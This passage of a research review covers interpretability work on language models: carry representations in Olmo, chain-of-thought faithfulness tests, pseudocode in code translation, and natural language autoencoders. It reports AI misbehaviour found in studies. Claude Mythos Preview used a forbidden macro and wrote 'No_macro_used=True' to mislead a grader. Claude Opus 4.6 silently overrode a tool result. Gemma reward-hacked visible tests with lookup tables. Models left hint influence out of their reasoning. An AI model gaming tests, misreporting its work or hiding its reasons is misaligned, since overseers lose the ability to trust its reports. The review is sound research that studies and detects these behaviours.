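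One intervention moved a hidden state along the direction the probe had found until it reached the average for the opposite carry. This had no more effect than moving it equally far in random directions. A second intervention used a program trained on 1,024 pairs to find the part of the hidden state that holds the carry, then swapped that part. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the complete predicted answer in one pair (1.6 per cent) for the imitation version and eight (12.5 per cent) for the final version. The swap was also imprecise, exchanging about half of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. Finally, Dalton replaced the hidden states at the eight positions just before the model worked out the relevant column, which produced the predicted answer in none of 64 pairs.

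*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a similar test, in which an intervention replaced the tens digit of 347 + 231 = 578 with the tens digit of 347 + 482 = 829. The model would have answered 628 if the intervention had also transferred the carry, and 528 if it had not. According to Dalton, interventions in that study failed to adjust the carries properly.

### Why the failed interventions leave the question open

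Olmo may still have a carry algorithm despite these failures. It might spread the carry over more positions and layers than Dalton changed. In Quirke and colleagues' small models, several components delivered the same carry and no single one was necessary, so changing only one could easily have had no effect. Olmo might also recover the carry from positions that Dalton didn't change.

The interventions also assumed that the carry is either 0 or 1. If Olmo represents it as a graded quantity, as Wen and colleagues suggest for Qwen3-4B, pushing every state towards one of two averages could move states to the wrong place. The search may also have failed to find the right part of the hidden state. Even on the pairs Dalton used to choose between versions of the intervention, it succeeded in less than 10 per cent of cases.

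A model that never carries would have produced the same failures. Like Claude, Olmo might estimate the size of the sum and look up the last digit, and a probe might detect carries only because they correlate with large digits. Researchers could run the same search on one of Quirke and colleagues' models, which are known to carry. If the search found the carry there, its failure in Olmo would be stronger evidence that Olmo doesn't carry. So far, carries in Olmo resemble variable roles, which Vasson and colleagues could read from hidden states but not control.

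Olmo added less accurately when it had to write the answer backwards, units first, although this order should suit a model that follows the ordinary written method, which starts with the units. The final version's accuracy fell from 86 to 57 per cent, and the imitation version's fell from 82 to 23. The easiest sums were those in which a carry passes through every column, and all three versions got at least 96.8 per cent of them right. The hardest were sums whose digits suggest a long chain of carries that doesn't occur, with 66 to 74 per cent correct. These results look more like sensitivity to familiar patterns than like working through the columns. But the backward test used an unfamiliar format and different sums, and some sums with long chains may have been familiar. One of the sums Dalton tested, 9999 + 1, was in the model's published training data.

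### Carries in the model's own text

A model that writes "carry the 1" can read the carry from its own text and doesn't have to keep it in a hidden state. So even if carrying plays no part in an immediate answer, it may play a part when the model writes out the steps. Dalton compared accuracy with and without written steps, counting only sums where the model finished both times:

| Version | Answer only (%) | With written steps (%) |
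|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.1 | 84.1 |
| Preference | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| Final | 86.9 | 93.1 |

Only the final version's gain was statistically significant. On the sums that both the imitation and final versions completed, the final version gained 3.8 points more, which could be chance.

The quality of the steps mattered more than which version read them. On 100 sums with two or four digits, the imitation version answered 89 per cent correctly and the final version 91 per cent after reading the imitation version's steps. After reading the final version's steps, they scored 96 and 95 per cent. Both versions got 98 or 99 per cent right without any steps, so for these easy sums the steps only introduced mistakes. Dalton also gave both versions the imitation version's steps for ten sums that each could answer directly but where those steps had led to a wrong result. The imitation version repeated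 the wrong result all ten times and the final version seven times.

Interrupting the steps had an even larger effect. When Dalton cut off the written steps for the same 100 sums two-thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, both versions got only 17 to 22 per cent right. They probably still had the information they needed, since the sum was still in the prompt, but the half-finished calculation may have made them more likely to write an intermediate number next.

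Dalton stopped the model from attending to one step at a time, and counted the step as important if this strongly changed the probabilities the model assigned to a later step or to the answer. Steps that applied a carry were more important in the preference and final versions than in the imitation version. But important steps didn't guarantee accuracy, since the preference version gained nothing from its steps overall.

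Dalton then hid steps while the models continued 51 four-digit sums that the final version had begun. Hiding only the step that applied a carry changed the corresponding digit about as often as hiding a random step. The model could probably still find the carry in the previous step, which calculated it. When Dalton hid both steps, the final version changed the digit significantly more often than when he hid a random pair. For the imitation version, the difference was within the margin of error.

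Hiding both steps also changed other digits and sometimes prevented the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't explain the whole effect. In subtraction, the versions differed less in how much the borrowing steps mattered.

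## Whether the model uses what it writes

Claude described carrying the 1 only after it had answered 95, so the description can't have helped it add. Olmo wrote its carry steps before the answer, and hiding them changed some of the digits. Likewise, pseudocode can influence an answer only if the model writes it first, and even then it may not, because the model may already have the answer. In the experiments with single-digit outputs, the correct digit was often in the hidden states before the model had written anything.

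Li and colleagues' restatements belong to neither group, because GPT-4o had no question to answer about the snippets. The round trip can't show whether a restatement affected how GPT-4o processed the snippet.

Most research on this question concerns *chains of thought*, the steps a model writes before it answers, usually in mathematics or general knowledge. The tests used in that research also work for pseudocode.

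### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies the important causes of a model's output and correctly describes how they work together. They name four conditions, which are easiest to see on the earlier `best` program, rewritten as a function:

```
def largest(items):
    best = 0
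    for x in items:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose a model has to work out `largest([3, 8, 5])`. It writes the following pseudocode and then answers 8:

```
1. Start with 0.
2. Go through the list and switch to any number larger than the current one.
3. Return the current number.
```

*Causal relevance* means that the steps affect the answer. A researcher could test this by changing step 1 to "Start with 10" and letting the model continue. If it still answers 8, it isn't using that step. Changing the step to "Start with 2" would be a useless test, because a model that followed the steps exactly would still answer 8.

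*Causal dependence* means that the model's answer comes from the steps it writes. If the prompt also contained the test `assert largest([3, 8, 5]) == 8`, the model could copy the 8 from there without using its pseudocode. Changing the 8 in the test to 9 would reveal the copying, because the model's answer would also change to 9.

*Completeness* means that the text mentions every critical influence. Barez and colleagues don't ask for a record of every internal operation. If the name `largest` led the model to expect a maximum, the pseudocode is incomplete because it leaves out that influence.

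*Soundness* means that the steps are correct reasoning. "Find the largest number in the list" is unsound, because the function returns 0 for [−2, −5]. But if the model answers −2 for that list, the wrong pseudocode may describe exactly how it read the function. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. It seems better to drop soundness for restatements of code, because otherwise a restatement that reveals a misunderstanding could never count as faithful.

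Many researchers assume, without testing it, that a model's chain of thought reflects its internal computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and the central claims of 21.7 per cent depended on this assumption. They also cite evidence against it. In one experiment, the prompt contained a hint giving an answer, and models often adopted that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

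### Deleting, corrupting and rewording steps

The simplest test is to remove some of the text. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) did this with six models on programming tasks they had already solved, and reports that cutting 10 to 30 per cent of the steps often preserved success on standard tasks but significantly reduced it on hard ones. A model may still succeed without a step it had been using, because the prompt or another step may contain the same information.

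Corrupting a step is more informative, because the wrong value can be traced through later steps. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a researcher changes "5 + 3 = 8" apples to "5 + 7 = 12". The model may continue with 8 without comment, point out that the problem says 3, or continue with 12. Continuing with 12 is the clearest evidence that the later text depends on the altered step. A model that corrects the mistake has evidently read the step too, so a correct final answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the text.

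A model may follow a step that it would reject if asked. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found that five code models mostly recognised an incorrect instruction as wrong when asked to judge it, but made more errors when they wrote code with that instruction in the prompt.

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) measures how much altering step i lowers the probability of the model's original answer:

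```
influence(i)  =  log p(answer | question, steps)
                 −  log p(answer | question, steps with step i altered)
```

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the influence is 1.10. If it falls only to 0.85, the influence is 0.06.

Researchers can also reword a step without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, it depended on the exact wording, as it might with a private abbreviation like `DR`. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used the step's meaning or ignored the step, so rewording is most useful when combined with corruption.

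### Giving the text to another model

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's chain of thought to other models. On 100 questions that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, five models agreed 25 per cent of the time without a shared chain of thought and 66 per cent with one. The researchers had first used another model to remove explicit answers from the chains of thought, so copying is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

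Some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43 per cent of the questions right with its own reasoning, but only 24 per cent when given the reasoning of a much smaller model. The reasoning clearly influenced the models that read it, including when it was wrong.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested when a chain of thought becomes useful to weaker models. They cut each one into ten segments and gave the weaker models the first segment, then the first two, and so on. With the complete text, these models did almost as well as the model that had written it. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the average gap was 0.17 percentage points.

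When the weaker models had to answer immediately, however, 94.5 per cent of their first correct answers on AIME came only after the answer had appeared in the text, so they were mostly copying it. When they could continue reasoning, 88 per cent of their first correct answers came before it appeared, so the unfinished text helped them find the rest.

A transfer test thus measures what a text offers a reader, not how the writer arrived at its answer.

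### Information that bypasses the text

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether the information behind an answer passes through the written text or comes directly from the prompt. They use three measures:

```
uncertainty  =  H( answer | text )
direct path  =  D( p(answer | prompt, text)  ‖  p(answer | text) )
necessity    =  D( p(answer | prompt, text)  ‖  p(answer | prompt) )
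```

H is the entropy, which is low if the text almost determines the answer. Jia and colleagues calculate it with a separate model to see what an outside reader could infer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. To obtain the distributions on the right, the researchers stop the answer from attending to the prompt or to the text. A faithful text should have low uncertainty, a weak direct path and high necessity.

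Suppose the model in the `largest` example gives the answer 8 these probabilities:

| What the answer can attend to | Probability of 8 |
|---|---|
| Prompt and pseudocode | 0.9 |
| Pseudocode only | 0.1 |
| Prompt only | 0.5 |

If we treat all other answers as one, the necessity is 0.37 and the direct path is 1.76. The pseudocode doesn't contain the list [3, 8, 5], so even a model that followed it exactly would have to look up the list in the prompt. The large direct path value therefore doesn't by itself show that the model took a shortcut. The measure suits execution traces better than pseudocode because traces contain the values.

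Even when the answer's attention to the prompt is blocked, information from the prompt can still reach the answer through the hidden states at the positions of the text the model wrote. Those states can contain information from the prompt that the words don't express.

Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models whose answers had changed because of a hint. Four judge models found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent. The uncertainty measure ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected, but the necessity measure reversed the order. The direct-path measure became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. The researchers therefore prefer to compare how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the representations of the prompt and of the text. This comparison gave the expected ranking.

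They also trained Gemma 3 4B to repair faulty programs, rewarding it for passing tests that it could see. It learned to write lookup tables, which list the expected output for each visible test, and soon passed nearly all of the visible tests but only about 32 per cent of hidden ones. After ordinary training, the written reasoning almost never contained the lookup table. When only the positions of the written reasoning could directly affect the weight updates, the model still cheated, but the table appeared much more often in its reasoning, where a reader could see it.

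### Omitting an influence

In hint experiments, researchers usually call a text unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the text doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a model, but what it includes may still be accurate and used by the model.

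To support this, they applied other tests to texts that the hint test had rejected. Replacing the whole text with three dots changed the answer in over 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. They also separated the hint's effect into two parts, where p is the probability of the hinted answer:

```
direct effect    =  p(hinted prompt, original text)  −  p(original prompt, original text)
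indirect effect  =  p(original prompt, hinted text)  −  p(original prompt, original text)
```

The "hinted text" is the text the model wrote after seeing the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models in the main experiment, on all three sets of questions. The texts therefore passed on some of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Some may have done so by stating the hinted answer, which a model could then copy.

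Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They drew many texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, with the professor's opinion as the hint, this chance was close to 90 per cent at k = 16. They take the increase with k as a sign that the model would mention the hint if it had more room. But the chance would rise with k even if the model mentioned the hint at random. If it did so in 13 per cent of its texts, the chance would reach 89 per cent at k = 16. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference in the smaller models.

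The disagreement with Barez and colleagues is partly about definitions, since they require a faithful explanation to be complete. Which definition is more useful depends on the question. The pseudocode for `largest` may have guided the answer even if it leaves out the influence of the function's name. But in that case, anyone who used it to predict what the model would do if the function were renamed could be badly wrong. Zaman and Srivastava's comparison would work here too, with a misleading name in place of the hint.

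### Writing code by way of another text

In some programming tasks, the restatement is an actual step. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Code Generation with Intermediate Languages*, had 11 models, all long out of date, solve 164 short tasks in two stages. The model first wrote a solution in English, pseudocode or another programming language, then wrote the program with that solution in view. These are the results for GPT-4, with changes in percentage points:

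| Target language | Solved directly (%) | English first | Pseudocode first | Same language twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 61.0 | +3.0 | −13.4 | +10.3 |
| Go | 68.3 | −2.4 | −6.1 | +5.5 |
| Java | 67.7 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +0.6 |
| Python | 76.8 | +6.1 | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| Rust | 42.1 | −0.6 | −14.6 | +20.1 |

In the last column, GPT-4 wrote the program, then rewrote it with its first answer in view but without any feedback. For three of the five languages, this worked better than writing either English or pseudocode first, so a gain from an intermediate text may come just from the second attempt. Across the six larger models, writing English first raised scores by 0.4 to 2.7 points on average, while writing pseudocode first lowered the average in every language except Java.

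Deng and colleagues also asked whether the intermediate solution had to be correct. Models that could solve a task in the intermediate language were not much more likely to succeed when they used it as an intermediate step than the task's difficulty would predict. But the researchers apparently tested this ability in separate attempts instead of checking the intermediate solutions the models had used, which would weaken any connection. The result was clearer when they supplied a correct solution in another programming language. The GPT models' success rate then rose by 21.6 points on average, while CodeLlama-70B's rose by only 3.5 points.

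*Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) reports a large benefit from pseudocode with a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 300 Python tasks, GPT-5 rated Gemini's direct solutions 4.31 out of 5 and those from a pipeline that wrote pseudocode first 4.78. This evidence doesn't show that pseudocode caused the gain, because the pipeline also generated tests and ran the code against them, and one of the rating criteria was how closely the code followed the benchmark's pseudocode. The benchmark allows a comparison of the same tasks with and without pseudocode, but the paper gives no results for that comparison.

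### Translating code through pseudocode

The most thorough study is the one on code translation in which DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode helped a smaller model rebuild programs. Chen and colleagues gave five models 9,690 translation tasks between six programming languages. A task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed the tests. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
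|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 92.1 | 82.9 | 62.0 |
| From pseudocode alone | 86.3 | 73.9 | 51.9 |
| From pseudocode, with the original code in view | 92.7 | 83.6 | 63.7 |
| Five attempts by the first method, five by the third | 95.9 | 89.1 | 70.5 |

Pseudocode alone made the results worse, but mixing the two methods helped because they failed on different tasks. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, replacing pseudocode with a third programming language made the mixture do worse in 109 of 120 comparisons, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement.

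The models solved 63.4 per cent of the hard tasks from pseudocode alone when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the pseudocode, up from 51.9 per cent when they wrote their own. The same models translated the pseudocode in both cases, so the better pseudocode must have caused the improvement.

Wrong pseudocode could also produce wrong code. One Python program contained this line:

```
sum = sum+nums[i] if nums[i]<=sum else nums[i]
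```

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B restated one line of code as `sum = max(sum, sum + nums[i])`. With a current sum of 2 and a next number of 5, the original line gives 5 and the restatement gives 7. The model repeated the mistake when it translated the code to Java, even when it could see the original line. It got the line right when it translated the code directly, without restating it first. The model also restated a loop as running "from 0 to length of nums", which leaves it unclear whether the last value is included. It then wrote a Go loop that ran one iteration too many.

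Two of the researchers examined 100 tasks in which direct translation succeeded and translation through pseudocode failed. The pseudocode was wrong in 66 per cent of them, incomplete in 27 per cent and ambiguous in 17 per cent, with some overlap. This sample can't show how often wrong pseudocode leads to wrong code, because it leaves out every case in which the model repaired the error, as GPT-4o did with its misplaced plus sign. The models were also prompted to treat the pseudocode as their primary guide and to consult the original only for missing details, so a model that repeated an error was partly following instructions.

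### The same model without the text

When better pseudocode leads to better translations, the model is using the text. But it may not represent code the way the pseudocode does when it writes nothing. Writing pseudocode gives the model more passes through its layers and lets it reread intermediate results. If it had already worked out the same steps in a usable form, writing them down should help less, so a gain suggests, if anything, that the model works differently without the text.

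The text may also lead the model to draw on other parts of its training. Pseudocode helped particularly with translation into Rust. Chen and colleagues suspect that models have seen few programs written in both Rust and another language, but more Rust code next to English descriptions. If so, pseudocode makes the task more like what the models saw in training.

One of Zaman and Srivastava's tests trains a model to forget a single step of its chain of thought, then checks whether its answer changes when it has to respond without writing any reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model was made to forget it. Those steps came from general-knowledge questions, though, where a step often states a fact. It would be much harder to make a model forget how one loop works without damaging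 its ability to program.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model's pseudocode clearly differs from the translation it wrote without pseudocode. The original Python program builds a new list in which each element is the smaller of the original element and the one before it (the last element counts as coming before the first), so [1, 5, 9] becomes [1, 1, 5]. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite correctly included a new array in its pseudocode, and the Java program it wrote from that pseudocode was right. When it translated the Python directly, its Java program overwrote the array as it went along, which turns [1, 5, 9] into [1, 1, 1].

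## Translating hidden states into words

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote no intermediate text when it translated the Python program directly, so only its hidden states could have shown how it had read the list. A probe can test hidden states for a property a researcher chose in advance, such as whether the program needs a new array. Other methods put hidden states into words without starting from such a property. Their output can resemble a code comment, but it describes a vector inside the model.

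### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

To choose its next token, a model multiplies the hidden state from its last layer by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix W to the hidden state from an earlier layer:

```
scores at layer k  =  W · normalise(hidden state at layer k)
```

The highest scores go to the tokens the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at layer k. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 12-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The lens might first show C among the top 20 candidates at layer 6, then in first place by the last layer.

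They also point out that a middle layer may store information in a format the final matrix can't decode. *PatchLens* adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token. Context-stripped decoding, the method used on programs with single-digit answers, avoids the format problem by running the remaining layers. Anthropic's newer Jacobian lens is also meant to correct for the format. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, however, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Results from such old models may not carry over to current ones.

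### What the lens finds in code

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama 2, an early open model, as it translated words from languages such as French into Chinese. The model seemed to pass through English in its middle layers before producing the Chinese word.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended this to code in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*. They had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate short programs between seven programming languages, feeding them the correct translation token by token so that an early mistake wouldn't affect later predictions. At every layer, they took the ten highest-scoring tokens and looked them up in an English dictionary and in lists of keywords and built-in names from 22 programming languages.

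In the first half of the layers, neither English words nor keywords were noticeably probable. From about layer 15 of 32, both probabilities rose sharply and at first exceeded that of the correct next token. They then declined, and the correct token became more probable. English words were the most common. Among the programming languages, the one the model was translating into was the most common, followed by C++ and C#.

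In one example, CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range with two dots, as in `0..10`. The middle layers yielded words such as "range", "interval", "until" and "through", which aren't keywords in either language. "Until" fits because `0..10` stops at 9, whereas "through" would normally include 10. These words show that the model was dealing with a range, but not whether it had the last value right, which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got wrong in its Go loop.

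The lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it would produce words or symbols whatever the hidden state contained. This mixture of English and keywords is therefore weak evidence of internal pseudocode. English also has far more words than any programming language has keywords, and many keywords, such as `for` and `while`, are English words.

Kargaran and colleagues also used a measurement that doesn't depend on vocabulary, counting how often a snippet's hidden states resembled those of its translation more than those of any other snippet. In layers near the end of the model, this happened about 90 per cent of the time on average. But the translations used the same variable names, which could explain some of the resemblance.

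Kargaran and colleagues suggest using English or a central programming language as an intermediate step in translating code. But in the translation experiments, pseudocode alone did worse than direct translation, so words that appear in a model's middle layers don't necessarily make a good intermediate text.

### Training one model to describe another

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces several sentences instead of single tokens, the *natural language autoencoder*. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted form, which here is English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of the same model:

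1. The *target* reads a text, and the researchers save its hidden state at one position, typically about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. The *verbaliser* receives this hidden state inside a fixed prompt, in the place where the vector of an ordinary token would go. It writes four or five short pieces of text describing the hidden state, without seeing what the target read.
3. The *reconstructor*, which lacks the later layers, reads the description and produces a vector.
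4. The squared distance between this vector and the original hidden state is the error. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small one.

These steps don't require the text to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Both models are therefore first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a text and guesses what a model would be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser is also penalised for drifting too far from the style of these summaries.

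They measure success by the share of variance explained:

```
variance explained  =  1  −  average ‖h − ĥ‖²  /  average ‖h − m‖²

h   original hidden state
ĥ   hidden state rebuilt from the description
m   mean of all the hidden states
```

A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the real hidden states is 0.5 for the mean and 0.15 for the reconstructor, the score is 0.7. Training on the summaries typically gave a score between 0.3 and 0.4, and the joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

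### The same round trip with a different object

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, calls this a round trip. It has the same shape as the one Li and colleagues used on code:

| | Round trip on code | Round trip on a hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a snippet | a vector from one layer and position |
| Writer | GPT-4o | verbaliser |
| Reader | GPT-4o | reconstructor |
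| Comparison | shared n-grams and subtrees | squared distance |
| Training | none | writer and reader together |

Rebuilt code can be run and tested on new inputs, but the score for a description of a hidden state only compares two vectors. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough to identify a hidden state and still be wrong about what that state does. Similarly, `DR` was enough to identify a pandas function without explaining it. Both scores can also miss small errors. One wrong operator hardly lowers the similarity score of a long line, and a single carry may account for so little of the variance that a description could get it wrong and still score well.

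*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) shows how far reconstruction and truth can diverge. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. One started from Claude's usual summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the claims in the descriptions with the original texts:

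| Starting summaries | Variance explained | Claims that fitted the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.70 | 7.6 |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7 |

Much of the score may come from the end of each description, which usually quotes the last token the target had read. Claude almost always quoted the ending correctly even when it had to make up everything else. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each summary reached 0.67.

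Training does remove text that carries no information. In another experiment, the researchers ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared within the first 12 per cent of the joint training.

Copying is also a problem when translating hidden states into words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried a version whose verbaliser received hidden states from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description reached 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-position version. The difference of about 0.16 measures what the description adds to a short copy, as the lift does in a round trip on code.

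### An answer that ignored the tool

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, the user asked Claude to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

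Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to Claude's hidden states, and the resulting descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's. References to deception appeared only at the position of the reported answer. The researchers take this to mean that Claude registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

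They then used an *attribution graph*, which estimates how strongly different features contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem. When Claude wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's 492, but more strongly on the earlier result.

Someone who saw only that Claude ran the code and then gave a number would naturally assume the number came from the code. In another case, Opus 4.6 consistently calculated 24 in its written work but kept answering 48. The researchers suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers.

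The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it only estimates influence. A stricter test would replace the early hidden states with those from a problem whose answer is 481 and check whether Claude then reports 481. The descriptions also don't show how Claude calculated 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what a hidden state contains at one point, not the algorithm behind it, so the method alone couldn't have settled whether Olmo carries digits.

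### Checks that restatements of code could borrow

To test whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their parts or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so it can't have depended much on the exact wording. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the score considerably, but shortening also removes information.

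The same test would work on a restatement of code. Another model would rewrite the restatement in plain words before the reader received it. If `DR` means something only to the writer and the reader, the reader should write worse code from the rewritten version. Reordering would work for a dictionary or a table but not for pseudocode, because the order of the steps matters.

Paraphrasing can't detect every private code. If the writer and the reader both swap "adder" and "multiplier", a good paraphrase will preserve the swap. The autoencoder that started from false statements might pass a translation test for the same reason.

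Deleting a single true claim from a description damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims by. With code, deletion would show which parts of a restatement the reader needs. If the reader still writes `os.kill` without the heading "terminate_process", the round trip didn't depend on that heading. One would still have to check what the call does to find out whether the heading is true.

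In a comparison of the description at a text's last token with those at the nine tokens before it, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. For code, a researcher could collect several restatements of one snippet and give more weight to the details they share. But a model can repeat a mistake, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the misleading name `attraction`.

### Editing the description of a formula

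A description can also be the starting point for an intervention. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer, but the system prompt contained this formula:

```
reward(x)=0.2*(x%2==0)
```

The condition `x%2==0` is true for even numbers, and Python treats true as 1 in a multiplication, so an even number gets a reward of 0.2 and an odd number gets 0. Claude almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. But the descriptions of its hidden states correctly restated the formula, mentioning that even numbers were rewarded.

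The researchers took the description from the end of the formula and changed the reward to a penalty. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, then added the difference to Claude's hidden state at that position. Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. A similar edit to change the planned rhyme in a poem worked about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation of the number experiment, in which the added vector may have acted like a new sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. If so, Claude's response to the vector doesn't show that the original description of Claude's belief was correct. Claude also chose even numbers more often when the researchers increased the reward, which is separate evidence that it had understood the formula. But its behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and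 the experiment doesn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

### Themes and details

Descriptions of hidden states often include things that weren't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of the claims about theme in the Opus 4.6 descriptions fitted the text, compared with 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details. Anthropic therefore reads descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods.

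This is a serious limitation for studying code, where the theme is rarely in doubt. "Adds up a nested list", for example, has the right theme but the wrong nesting depth. The percentages also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original. Claims about a model's reasoning are much harder to check.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by rewarding accurate claims during a short final phase of training. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vaguer.

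A verbaliser may also supply its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined earlier methods of describing hidden states and found that the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge more than the target's. The methods could pass some common tests without access to the target's hidden states. A verbaliser that recognised a program could therefore explain it correctly even if the target had misread it.

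### Uses on code and mathematics in 2026

Nobody seems to have used natural language autoencoders yet to study systematically how models read ordinary programs. When Anthropic's researchers applied them to code, they were mainly interested in the model's motives. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, used one anyway, and put `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. A comment saying that this line sets a variable to true would be accurate, but the descriptions of the hidden states presented the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. Claude's output never mentioned that purpose.

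Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal unwritten calculations. They had Qwen3-8B answer 4,913 mathematics problems with only a number, then described its hidden state just before each answer. Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether at least one of five descriptions mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula, which relates the solutions of an equation to its coefficients. Descriptions passed this check more often during the first 100 rounds of training, then less often, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that naming the technique may not improve reconstruction enough to justify the extra words. Even when a description mentions a plausible technique, Qwen may have used a different one.

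In another experiment from 2026, several methods of reading hidden states, including autoencoders, were no better than the conversation alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. If that holds for code, descriptions of hidden states would help little in predicting what a model does when someone renames a function.

Vasson and colleagues put hidden states into words in a different way in their study of variable roles. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features, and took short labels for some of these features from a public database. In Gemma 3 4B, a feature with the label "highest or lowest extremes" responded to code that searches for a minimum:

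```
for x in arr:
    if x < min:
        min = x
```

The same feature responded to an English sentence about finding the lowest fares. The label fits both the code and that sentence, but it leaves out the conditional update that makes `min` a most-wanted holder. Single features recognised most-wanted holders with an average precision of 75 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for probes that used the whole hidden state and 90 per cent for a classifier that only counted character sequences in the code.
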